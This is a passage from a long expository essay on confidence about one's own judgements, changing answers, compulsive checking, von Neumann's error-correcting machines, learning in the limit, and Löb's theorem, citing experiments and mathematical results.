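In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition* (2022), Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues showed twelve experienced observers, including three of the researchers, two striped patches side by side for half a second. The observer said which patch had the wider stripes, then rated her confidence in that answer as high or low. After every two trials, she chose the one on which she thought her confidence rating better reflected how she had done, and rated her confidence in that choice as high or low. Each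 observer completed 800 trials and so made 400 such choices. The researchers had adjusted the stripes to each person's eyesight, which made the task fairly hard, and observers picked the right patch 78 per cent of the time on average.

The better of two confidence ratings can be the lower one. If an observer guessed on the first trial and gave it a low rating, then gave the second a high rating with some misgivings, the low rating is probably the better one. Observers preferred a low rating to a high one on 34 per cent of trials on average, so they had apparently understood that they were to choose the better rating, not the trial they felt surer about.

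Observers were right more often when their confidence was high. That difference was larger on the trials they chose than on the ones they declined, and the advantage of the chosen trials was larger when observers were highly confident in their choice. People can therefore judge their confidence, and their judgement of that confidence, better than chance. Recht and colleagues call these third-order and fourth-order judgements, counting the answer about the stripes as the first and the confidence rating as the second.

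The researchers compared the observers with an ideal observer, whose eyesight is as imperfect as theirs but who makes no further mistakes. Suppose she measures the difference between the patches on some scale and reports high confidence when it is more than 1. If the difference is 0.1 on the first trial and 1.2 on the second, she gives a low rating and then a high one. The first difference is 0.9 from her cut-off and the second only 0.2, so she prefers the first rating. She is highly confident of that choice if the gap between these distances, 0.7, exceeds a second cut-off.

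All of an observer's judgements reuse the same two glimpses, and the judgements become less informative at higher orders. According to Recht and colleagues, telling an ideal observer from one who answered at random could take up to 8,000 trials at the fifth order, for a test as precise as the one at the third. An observer who never tired would face this limit too, so Hume's explanation is at best incomplete. The extra judgements also did not seem to strain the observers much. When ten of them returned for a session in which they judged only the stripes and their confidence, their confidence ratings were about as good as before.

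On average, the observers fell further behind the ideal at each level. Recht and colleagues explain this by two kinds of noise, one that corrupts the evidence itself and carries over to every later judgement, and one that affects only the current report. They needed the second kind because some observers did better, relative to the ideal, at a higher level than at a lower one, which could not happen if all the noise accumulated. But the evidence for this model over its rivals is weak. On the more cautious of two statistical comparisons, it had a 0.38 probability of best describing most people, against 0.33 for a model with a constant amount of noise and 0.29 for one in which all the noise accumulates.

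Two other groups have tested third-order judgements, with mixed results. In *Knowing that you know that you know*, Sherman and Seth (2024) analysed data from 30 participants, who judged which side of a screen had more dots and predicted an "exam grade" from A to D for each answer. After every two trials, they chose the trial on which they thought their predicted grade was closer to the true grade. On one measure, the predicted grades separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on the chosen trials, but there was no difference on the standard measure, which adjusts for how well people do the task itself. The advantage disappeared when Sherman and Seth left out trials with extreme grades, so they suspect that participants simply picked the trials on which they had felt very sure or very unsure.

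That shortcut is close to what the ideal observer does when she picks the trial furthest from her cut-off. Sherman and Seth's result therefore suggests that third-order judgement can be much simpler than it sounds, but doesn't show that people lack it.

*Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition* (Zheng, Recht and Rahnev, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from a similar task with 36 people. In one condition, participants rated their confidence as high or low and then made a third-order judgement, saying how certain they were of that rating. In the other, they rated their confidence once, on a scale from 1 to 4. Zheng and colleagues scored the ratings by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 as the ideal for someone of that ability. The score was 0.96 when participants were certain of their rating and 0.46 when they were not. Treating 1 and 4 on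 the single scale as "certain" and 2 and 3 as "uncertain" gave almost the same scores, 0.98 and 0.45, so the third-order judgement added no measurable noise.

The wording may partly explain this. Participants who reported high confidence then had to say whether they were absolutely confident or just had a strong feeling, which is nearly the same as choosing between the top two points of a four-point scale. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in participants who had not yet seen the four-point scale, but those participants could still have understood the question that way.

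The absence of extra noise seems to conflict with the decline that Recht and colleagues found, but their third-order task required observers to remember and compare two trials. When they moved this comparison to the second order in another experiment, much of its noise appeared there instead. Some of the decline therefore probably came from the type of task rather than the level of judgement.

### Changing an answer

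An ideal observer who reconsiders the same glimpse may lose confidence in her answer, but she never has a reason to switch, because she has already chosen the patch that her evidence favours. She needs further evidence, such as a fact she remembers later, to conclude that she was wrong. Students who review their exam answers often find such evidence.

Most people believe they should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice test. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, report that nearly all the research contradicts this. Most changes are from wrong to right, and students who change answers usually improve their scores. In a summary for NYU Stern, the researchers add that changes were twice as likely to produce a right answer as a wrong one. None of the 33 studies they reviewed found that students lost marks by changing answers.

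A student who changes an answer has in effect judged that her first answer was wrong. If two-thirds of changes end in a right answer, at most a third of these judgements were mistaken. The true share is probably lower, because some of the remaining changes replace one wrong answer with another, and in those cases the judgement was correct.

These figures cover only the answers that students decided to change, which is a very selective sample. Suppose a student gets 80 of 100 questions right at first and then doubts 20 of her answers. She changes the nine she doubts most, which corrects six mistakes and spoils three right answers, so she gains three marks. If she had also changed the other eleven, she might have corrected three more mistakes and spoiled eight more right answers, leaving her two marks worse off than if she had changed nothing. The evidence supports changing an answer for a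 good enough reason, but not changing every answer one doubts.

We also learn little about the quality of a review by counting changes. This student spoiled only three of her 80 right answers, so her keep rate is 77/80, or about 0.96. She corrected six of her 20 wrong answers, so her repair rate is 6/20, or 0.3. We cannot calculate either rate from the changes alone, because both depend on the answers she left as they were.

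Kruger, Wirtz and Miller attribute the popular belief that students should stick with their first answer partly to regret. Students reproach themselves more for changing a right answer than for failing to change a wrong one. As a result, they probably remember the first kind of mistake better, and so overestimate how often they are mistaken when they think an answer is wrong.

### Changes of mind within a single decision

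Some people revise a decision while still carrying it out. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* describes a task devised by Arbora Resulaj and colleagues, who published their results in 2009. People watched a cloud of dots and reported which way it was drifting by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. Because the hand moves continuously, an observer can see someone start towards one target and then swerve to the other.

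In a similar experiment, reported in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, the dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but the four participants still occasionally changed their minds. They did so most often when the dots' motion was weak and their first choices were more often wrong, and the changes tended to improve their accuracy. The usual explanation is that the brain is still processing the last of what the eyes saw when the hand starts to move.

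Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, tested 14 people on two versions of a task, one with two possible directions and one with four. Changes of mind improved the final choices in both versions, especially at intermediate difficulty, as one would expect, because an easy task leaves few mistakes to correct and a very hard one provides little evidence for correcting them.

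In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) observed that people sometimes changed their minds even when they received no more evidence after their first decision. Most of these changes followed an unusually slow first response, which suggests that these people had been unsure from the start.

With only two options, every change of mind either corrects a mistake or creates one (a false alarm), so the share of false alarms depends heavily on how often the first choice is wrong. Suppose a person reverses 8 per cent of her wrong choices and 2 per cent of her right ones. If 40 per cent of her first choices are wrong, then in every hundred choices she corrects 3.2 and spoils 1.2, so about 27 per cent of her changes are false alarms. If only 10 per cent are wrong, she corrects 0.8 and spoils 1.8, and the share rises to 69 per cent, although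 she is just as good at telling her right choices from her wrong ones. A person's belief that she has just made a mistake is therefore less reliable if she is seldom wrong. People partly avoid this problem by changing their minds mostly on hard trials.

### Repeated checking and distrust of memory

Going back over a decision can also damage a person's trust in her memory. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt first demonstrated this in 2003 by having healthy volunteers check the same things repeatedly and then testing their memory of the checks. According to *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of research on confidence and mental illness, the volunteers became less confident in their memories but remembered just as accurately as before. The review adds that several groups have replicated the result, both with real objects and with checks people did only in their heads.

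*What Checkers Actually Check* reports van den Hout and Kindt's finding that the volunteers' memories also became less vivid and detailed, and eventually hazy. This may explain the loss of confidence. Vivid memories are usually accurate, so it is reasonable to trust a hazy memory less. But someone who has checked a stove twenty times has twenty similar memories, and she may find the last one hard to picture even if she knows how she left the knobs. She then mistakenly takes the haziness as a sign that her memory is unreliable.

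In *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (2024), participants repeatedly checked either parts of their own bodies or objects. About 95 per cent could correctly name the last body part they had checked. Neither group's recall changed significantly after the repeated checks, though the change in the object-checking group was moderate in size and fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08). The experiment gives no good evidence that repeated checking affects the accuracy of memory, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

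The review of confidence and mental illness describes an experiment in which Carrie Cuttler and colleagues lowered participants' confidence in their memory. The participants then felt more doubt and stronger urges to check. Since checking also causes distrust, the two can form a loop. This resembles the decline in confidence that Hume described, except that here the decline comes from an inference from haziness.

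Distrust also seems to make people worse at choosing when and how to check. In *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* (2021), people who reported trusting their own minds less adjusted their checking less to how hard each judgement was, although the effect was only just significant (p = 0.039). *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) cites a study in which people who distrusted their memory tended to verify it in easy but less reliable ways, such as asking someone else. Unlike the person Aisha could radio, a friend who wasn't in the kitchen has no evidence about whether the stove is off.

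Some of this distrust is justified. Checking is a common symptom of obsessive–compulsive disorder, and *Memory Functions in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (2025) reports that patients who check compulsively have relatively intact memory for past events but often have trouble remembering to do things they had planned. Heavy checkers also do worse on some tests of working memory. These findings are correlational, so poor memory might lead to checking, or checking might interfere with memory. A patient may therefore have good reason to doubt that she will remember to turn off the stove, but much less reason to doubt her memory of having turned it off.

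### How people bring deliberation to an end

Most people do stop checking, and they are usually less confident of answers that took them longer. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of why they stop, which is that they think until they are confident enough. If that were so, someone with a target of 80 per cent would finish about 80 per cent confident whether she took five seconds or fifty. She would also think for ever if she could never reach her target.

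In 2014 the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed the Diminishing Criterion Model, which has two stopping rules. The first is a confidence standard that falls as time passes, and the second is a limit on how long a person will spend on one problem. Suppose that her standard starts at 90 per cent and falls by 10 points every 15 seconds, with a limit of 75 seconds:

- On an easy problem, she is 95 per cent confident almost at once and answers.
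- On a harder one, she starts at 30 per cent and gains 5 points every 15 seconds. After a minute, her confidence and her standard meet at 50 per cent and she answers. With a fixed standard of 90 per cent, she would have needed three minutes.
- On a third, she starts at 10 per cent and gains 2 points every 15 seconds. After 75 seconds, she is only 20 per cent confident, and she answers anyway or gives up because she has reached her limit.

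Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, describes the original evidence. Participants looked for a word that forms a phrase with each of three given words, and they rated their confidence every 15 seconds. Confidence usually rose as they worked, but when it started very low it stayed low. Some participants could answer "I don't know" instead of giving a solution. These participants still gave slow solutions with low confidence, which they should not have done if they were holding out for a fixed level of confidence. But they held back their slowest solutions, which fits a time limit.

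The main rival explanation is that people infer their confidence from effort, so a slow answer feels less likely to be right. Ackerman argues that this would produce a very strong link between time and confidence, but the observed link is moderate. This argument is not decisive, because noise in people's ratings would weaken even a strong link. Both processes may well be at work.

Lowering one's standard for confidence while thinking can be sensible rather than merely impatient. If a minute's thought has hardly raised a person's confidence, another minute probably won't either, so further thinking is worth less than it seemed at the start. A falling standard need not conflict with Staffel's benchmark view, since a participant who submits an answer at 50 per cent confidence has not concluded that it is right. Under this model, a compulsive checker might get stuck because each check lowers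 her confidence as fast as her standard falls. Her confidence then never reaches the standard, and only a time limit can stop her.

Ackerman's new study adds a third stopping rule, a low level of confidence at which people abandon a problem. In the first experiment, 42 Israeli students and 100 members of the public solved verbal analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?". They chose an answer, rated their confidence and then submitted the answer or withdrew it. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a withdrawn one counted for nothing. Since participants had to answer before withdrawing, Ackerman could see how often their doubts were justified:

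| Group and wording of the option | Answers withdrawn | Average confidence in them | Withdrawn answers that were right | Submitted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, "I don't know" | 13.3% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 73.6% |
| Public, "I don't know" | 12.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 74.4% |
| Public, "skip" | 14.8% | 36.5% | 36.6% | 76.9% |

About a third of the withdrawn answers were right, so the doubts about them were mistaken. But the participants' average confidence in the withdrawn answers was close to the proportion that were right, so they had judged the risk well. Withdrawing was also the better choice, because an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right loses two-thirds of a point on average.

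The confidence level below which people gave up did not seem to fall with time. Among submitted answers, people were less confident in slower ones, with average correlations between −0.29 and −0.40. Among withdrawn answers, the average correlations were close to zero. But each person withdrew only about four answers, and the individual correlations varied widely, so this experiment alone is weak evidence for a constant threshold. Across Ackerman's three experiments, with 596 participants, this threshold stayed much the same whatever the task, the rewards or the time spent, though changing the rewards did affect how often people gave up.

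## Reliable machines built from unreliable parts

The people in these experiments had to check their judgements with the same minds that made them. An engineer can instead build several copies of a part and compare their outputs, but the parts that do the comparing can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can be reliable if the parts that correct errors fail as often as the parts they correct. He presented this work, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published it in 1956.

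He treated error as a normal part of a machine's operation rather than as an accident. In his simplest model, every part gives the wrong output with the same probability e on each operation, whatever the other parts are doing. He could assume that e is below 1/2, because a part that is wrong more than half the time can be used to compute the opposite function, which it gets right more than half the time.

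Without correction, stored information is gradually lost. Von Neumann's example is a memory part that only feeds its last output back to itself. If p is the probability that the stored value is right and e is the probability of an error in each cycle, then after another cycle the value is right with probability (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p). This is the rule from the corrected version of Hume's argument, in the special case that leads to 1/2. If e is 0.005, the stored value is right with a probability of 0.68 after 100 cycles and 0.503 after 500. Von Neumann stressed that the output becomes irrelevant rather than wrong, since by then it is almost unrelated to the input.

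### Taking a vote

Suppose the engineer builds three copies of a machine, gives them all the same input and connects them to a voting part, which returns the answer that at least two of them gave. Each copy is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3h²(1 − h), because any of the three could be the one that is right, and the probability that all three are wrong is h³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³.

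The voting part gives the opposite of the majority's answer with probability e. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voting part works, or if the majority is right and the voting part fails. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives

h(next) = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

The engineer can repeat the arrangement at every stage of a long machine, with each input to a vote coming from its own earlier vote, so that the inputs stay independent. The probability of error then follows this recurrence. One of its fixed points is always 1/2, because if the copies are guessing, the majority is guessing too. The other two are

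h = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

and they are separate from 1/2 only if e is below 1/6. With e = 0.005, the lower one is about 0.0051. The table follows a machine with good parts that starts from a poor signal, and a machine with bad parts that starts from a good one:

| Votes so far | Error with e = 0.005 | Error with e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.263 |
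| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.331 |
| Limit | 0.0051 | 0.5 |

The limit of 1/6 comes from the case where the copies are only slightly better than guessing. A vote multiplies their advantage by 1.5, and the faults of the voting part multiply it by 1 − 2e. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) is more than 1, which requires e to be below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, the error drifts to 1/2 from any starting point, and the machine loses all its information, just as the memory part did.

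So unreliable parts can make a reliable machine, if they are good enough. The parts that correct errors can be as unreliable as the rest, and no further parts have to check them. Almost all of the remaining 0.0051 chance of error comes from the possibility that the last voting part fails, and von Neumann pointed out that no output can be more reliable than the part that delivers it. Voting can't correct that last error, but it stops earlier ones from accumulating.

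The method also requires each copy to start with an error rate below 1/2. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the same votes with e = 0.005 drive the error rate up to 0.9949, because voting reinforces whatever answer the majority tends to give, whether or not it is true.

### Why a vote does more than a review

When one faculty reviews its own last verdict, the probability of being right after the review is a linear function of the probability before it, so repeated reviews can settle at no more than one value. The bookkeeper's credence, for example, ended at the same value wherever it started. Von Neumann observed that restoring a signal to a single level destroys information, because a system with only one stable state cannot store any. The voting rule is a curve with two stable points, one near 0 and one near 1, so a signal that starts out mostly right stays mostly right.

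The curve comes from the squared term. If the voting part works, a vote goes wrong only when two independent errors coincide, whereas a lone reviewer can go wrong through a single lapse. If each copy is wrong once in a hundred times, two errors coincide about 3 times in 10,000.

The bookkeeper's repeated checks also followed a straight-line rule, yet they settled at a respectable 0.94 because each check went back to the column of figures. A part deep inside a machine receives only what earlier parts pass on, not the original input, so the machine has to carry spare copies of the information throughout. More generally, information stored anywhere during a computation decays and needs active maintenance, so a reliable computer with unreliable parts must do many things in parallel (Gács 1986).

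### The price in parts

A useful machine has to compute as well as vote. The three inputs to a vote should all be the same, so a single wrong input doesn't change the outcome. A computing part combines inputs that can differ even when all of them are correct, and an error in any one can make the result wrong. The part's chance of error can therefore be as high as e + 3h.

Von Neumann's first complete construction takes a vote on every input before each computing step. The error stays bounded only if the votes remove at least as much error as the computing step adds, which requires e to be below 0.0073, a far stricter limit than 1/6. He did not regard 0.0073 as a fundamental limit, since more rounds of voting at each step would relax it. The number of parts was a more serious problem. Each extra step in the calculation triples it, so a calculation with 160 consecutive steps would multiply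 the number of parts by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, a factor he put at somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

His better method, multiplexing, carries every signal on a bundle of lines. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between is a malfunction. Computing parts work on the bundles line by line, which can roughly double the share of wrong lines in a single step. A restoring stage then splits each line into three, shuffles the branches and takes votes among groups of three. If its own parts were perfect, this stage would reduce the share of wrong lines from 7 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. The shuffling is essential because the three branches of one line always agree, so a vote among them would correct nothing.

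Von Neumann found that, with a simple two-input part, the method can work only if e, the part's chance of error, is below 0.0107. With e = 0.005, one operation on bundles of 1,000 lines fails about 3% of the time, and with 10,000 lines it fails less than once in a billion times. The result can be far more reliable than any single part because the whole bundle carries it. But anyone who wants a single "yes" or "no" has to read the bundle with some device, which has its own chance of error.

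Von Neumann applied the method to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of about 14,000 lines. Since the method uses about three parts per line, the 2,500 tubes would become roughly 100 million. At this size, a quarter more lines would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He considered so many parts impractical with the technology of his day, though perhaps not unreasonable for a brain, which has very many small parts. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was still unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

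### Proofs about the threshold

The gap between 0.0073 and 1/6 left open how bad the parts of a computing machine could really be. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts how later mathematicians closed it for parts with three inputs. Nicholas Pippenger was the first to prove that there is an upper limit on tolerable noise. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller then established that the limit is exactly 1/6 for formulas, which are circuits in which each part's output goes to only one other part. William Evans and Leonard Schulman extended the result to parts with any odd number of inputs, k:

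limit = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k·C)

Here C is the number of ways to choose half of k − 1 things. For k = 3, C is 2 and the limit is 1/6. For k = 5, C is 6 and the limit rises to about 0.23, so votes with more inputs can work with less reliable parts. Parts with two inputs are harder to analyse because a vote of two can tie. Their limit is established in Unger's own paper.

*Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes how the scheme of Hajek and Weller works. Rounds of voting alternate with rounds of computing. The computing parts can have any error rate below 1/2, as long as the voting parts, which correct the errors, stay below their own stricter limit. Even if a computing part is barely better than a coin toss, enough rounds of voting can amplify its slight bias toward the right answer.

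These exact limits apply to formulas. For circuits in general, *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites a looser bound by Evans and Schulman, which rules out reliable computation with three-input parts only when e is above about 0.21.

### Errors that the copies share

Everything so far assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that with probability c something makes all of them fail together. The vote is then unanimous and wrong, and adding copies does not help. In the table, each copy is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the voting part is perfect. In the last column, one of those 5 percentage points comes from failures that strike every copy at once:

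| Copies | Error if failures are independent | Error if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0147 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0106 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

The engineer can make the error as small as she likes by adding copies if they fail independently, but she can't get it below 0.01 if they share failures. With seven copies, nearly all the remaining mistakes are unanimous, so the copies' agreement can mislead her in a way that a single copy can't.

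In a long machine, shared failures make errors accumulate by the same straight-line rule as in the memory part. If each stage has a probability c of reversing all the copies of a signal together, and c is only one in a million, the output is wrong about 9 per cent of the time after 100,000 stages, even if every vote is perfect.

Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that every part has a constant chance of failure, independent of its inputs, history and surroundings, but he did not attempt the more realistic calculation. He also warned that when signals travel in loops, a machine can preserve an old mistake indefinitely if a signal keeps returning to the part it came from. The shuffling therefore has to send the signal somewhere else each time. He proposed a shuffle that he thought would work, but he did not prove it.

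In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch writes that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fire, and still think, speak and walk. This is hard to explain by voting among neurons, because alcohol affects them all at once. The pilot with hypoxia would have the same problem if she took a vote among several fuel calculations.

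Exact copies of a machine also share its design faults. In 1977 the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed having separate teams write programs for the same task and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. They conjectured that independent work would make identical faults much less likely. That is plausible for careless slips, but less so for mistakes in a step that most programmers find difficult. Voting also cannot reveal an error in the specification given to all the teams.

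Quantum computers provide a physical test of both the threshold and the effect of shared errors. Their basic units, qubits, lose information easily, so engineers spread one protected qubit over many physical ones and use other qubits, which also make errors, to detect faults. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that each step up in the size of the code divided the error rate by about 2.14. The largest version used 101 qubits and preserved information 2.4 times as long as the best of them could alone. An ordinary computer, far more reliable than the qubits, interpreted the measurements. In a simpler code, the error rate stopped falling at about one in 10 billion per cycle, because roughly once an hour a burst of errors struck many qubits together. *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*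 (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) links such bursts to radiation, which shifts the frequencies of many qubits at once. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a different kind of machine, which uses trapped ions. There, each step up in size divided the error rate by about 12, and the rate fell to about 5 in a million per cycle. The team found no significant correlation between errors far apart in time, but their largest code ran for only about 580,000 cycles, too few to reveal a limit like the one Google found.

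## Learners that reach the right answer without knowing it

Von Neumann's machines make errors at a low but steady rate for as long as they run. Some methods of inquiry eventually stop making errors, though the person using them usually can't tell whether they have stopped.

Suppose the bookkeeper's year-end program has been running since this morning, and she wonders whether it will ever finish, or "halt". She can answer "no" for as long as it runs and switch to "yes" if it halts. She is right from the start if it never halts, and if it does, she changes her answer once and is right from then on.

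Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) gives a general theory of rules like this one. An ordinary decision procedure gives one answer and stops. Putnam allowed a procedure to change its answer any finite number of times, as long as the last answer is right, and no one has to be able to tell which answer is the last. Researchers now call this idea learning in the limit. E. Mark Gold published a paper on it in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

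### How many changes of mind a question needs

Now suppose the bookkeeper has two programs, P and Q, and asks whether it is true that P halts and Q does not. She runs both, and answers "yes" whenever P has halted and Q is still running, and "no" otherwise. Her answers depend on what the programs do:

| What the programs do | Her answers | Changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Neither halts | no | 0 |
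| Q halts, and P halts later or never | no | 0 |
| P halts and Q never does | no, yes | 1 |
| P halts and Q halts later | no, yes, no | 2 |

In the last row, her second change undoes her first, much as defeating a defeater reinstates a belief. She is back at "no", but now she knows that nothing can make her change again, because both programs have halted.

For any number n, some question may require a learner to change her answer n times. If she asks whether an odd number of the n programs on a list will halt, she has to reverse her answer each time one halts. Putnam proved that a fixed maximum number of changes is enough for exactly those questions that one can build with "and", "or" and "not" from questions like "does this program halt?", where a true "yes" can eventually be confirmed. If the question is whether at least one of n statements of the form "P halts and Q does not" is true,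 2n changes are enough.

A learner can answer more questions if the number of times it changes its answer is always finite but has no fixed maximum. These are the questions a person could decide outright if she had an infallible source to tell her which programs halt. But no such learner can correctly settle, for every program, whether it halts on every whole number. Suppose somebody claims to have a rule that eventually does this. A critic can write a program that runs the rule on the program's own code and, when given the number n, halts once the rule has answered "no" n times. If the rule settles on "no", it gives that answer endlessly, so the program halts on every number and "no" is wrong. If the rule settles on "yes" after, say, seven answers of "no", the program runs forever when given the number 8, so "yes" is wrong.

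### Why the learner cannot tell that she has finished

No general rule can establish when the bookkeeper's "no" about a program, such as the year-end program, is final. With such a rule, she could always find out in a finite time whether a program halts, because either it would halt or she would learn from the rule that it never will. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Given any such method, someone could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

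When the learner's program halts, she knows that her "yes" is final, but she can never be sure of a "no". With P and Q, she can never be sure of a "yes". If she knows the maximum number of times she will need to change her answer to a question, she can be certain once she has changed it that many times. Until then, she may have to change it again.

The bookkeeper doesn't need to know that she has finished. Putnam points out that someone who always treats the latest answer as correct will make only finitely many mistakes. If the employer who demanded endless checks had let her act on her current answer, she would have ended up acting on the right one, even if she couldn't prove it was right.

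This does end the regress, but the guarantee is much weaker than it seems. "Finitely many" can be an enormous number, and the guarantee doesn't apply to today's answer. A rule that gave random answers for a thousand years and only then began to look at the programs would still satisfy Putnam's definition. If the bookkeeper has to decide tonight whether to cancel the year-end program, she would do better to ask how long such programs usually take.

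The guarantee also depends on which possibilities the learner has to distinguish and what she gets to see. In 1967 Gold applied the idea to languages. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, he considered a learner who receives information, by a specified method, about an unknown language from a specified class. Suppose, for example, that a teacher has chosen a finite set of numbers and shows the learner its members one at a time, with repetitions. If the learner always guesses "exactly the numbers I have seen", she will be right after finitely many changes to her guess, but she will never know that no new number is coming.

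If the set might also contain every whole number, no rule can be sure to succeed. A hostile teacher can keep showing the learner 1 until she guesses the set containing only 1, as she eventually must, since that may be the right answer. He then shows her 2 until she guesses the set of 1 and 2, and continues in the same way. Every number eventually appears, so the right answer is the set of all whole numbers, but she never stops changing her guess. She could succeed if he also told her which numbers were missing. She would guess "all numbers" until she heard of a missing one, and "the numbers I have seen" from then on.

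### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

The bookkeeper's rules about programs include no claims about their own reliability. Many reasoners would like to go further and believe that whatever they prove is true, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle. It applies to formal systems that can express enough arithmetic to encode statements about their own proofs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, states that if you can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, then you can prove the claim.

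Suppose a system endorsed all its own proofs, proving for every claim that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every claim, including 1 = 2, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system can endorse its proofs only for claims it can already prove, so the endorsement adds nothing.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Let C be any claim for which the system has proved "if C is provable, then C". Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then C". The argument goes as follows:

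1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. L together with "L is provable" yields C, so C is provable too.
3. The system has already proved that if C is provable, then C. So C is true.
4. The system can carry out the first three steps itself, and in doing so it proves "if L is provable, then C". But that sentence is L.
5. So L is provable. The system can prove this as well, and C follows.

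The argument needs little more than a system that draws simple inferences and can verify its own proofs. Standard theories of knowledge and belief similarly assume that ideal people believe what follows from their beliefs and know what they believe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of the best-known theories become inconsistent when they also allow self-referential sentences. Avoiding the inconsistency requires weakening an assumption that looked harmless, and the paper proposes two replacement theories that, it argues, still give a defensible picture of human knowledge and belief.

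The bookkeeper could not sensibly believe that she was making a specific mistake at that moment. Löb's theorem adds a restriction in the opposite direction, since a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it never makes mistakes. A stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one consistent, as standard set theory does for the usual axioms of arithmetic. But set theory cannot prove its own consistency, and a system that could prove it would need a still stronger system to prove that it was consistent too. This regress would be vicious if arithmetic were worthless until certified, but mathematicians don't treat it that way. The theorem gives them no reason to, because it limits what a system can prove about its proofs without showing that any of them is bad.

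The obstacle matters more to a reasoner deciding whether to rely on another reasoner at least as powerful as herself, which could be her own later self. If she requires proof that everything the other reasoner proves is true, she will not get it.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Löb's theorem can also lead a reasoner into a bad choice that no review of her proofs would reveal. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that can take either 5 or 10 dollars. It looks for proofs about what each action would bring, takes the 5 if it finds a proof that this brings more, and otherwise takes the 10. If it finds a proof that "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing", it takes the 5. The first half of that claim is then true, and so is the second, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the claim would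 therefore make it true. The program can prove that too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the claim itself and, given enough time to search, will take the 5.

Every step in this reasoning is valid and the claim is true, so the program has made neither a truth error nor, by the standards of logic, a process error. Its choice is still wrong. More thinking doesn't help, because the program's conclusion about the 10 dollars keeps it from running the one experiment that would test that conclusion.

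The same mechanism can produce trust that turns out to be justified. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies two copies of a program that can read each other's code. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other will cooperate. Both searches succeed if the limit is high enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, because a short enough proof that both copies cooperate would make them cooperate. Andrew Critch, who proved that version, assumed that a system can confirm a proof by a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first proof's length. The 2026 paper derives a weaker condition that is enough for the result, under which the second proof's length may grow as a fixed power of the first's.

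### Credences as market prices

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs like these treat a claim as either proved within the limit or not. A reasoner still looking for a proof needs something in between, which standard probability theory doesn't provide because it leaves no room for doubt about arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a theory of credences for reasoners who have not finished thinking.

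"Logical Induction" describes a person who writes down her credences in a new column of a spreadsheet every day, while a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, proves more and more theorems. Each credence is also a price. If her credence in a claim is 0.9, she must buy or sell shares in it at 90 cents. A share is worth 1 dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Traders look for mistakes in her prices. If she always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each new share.

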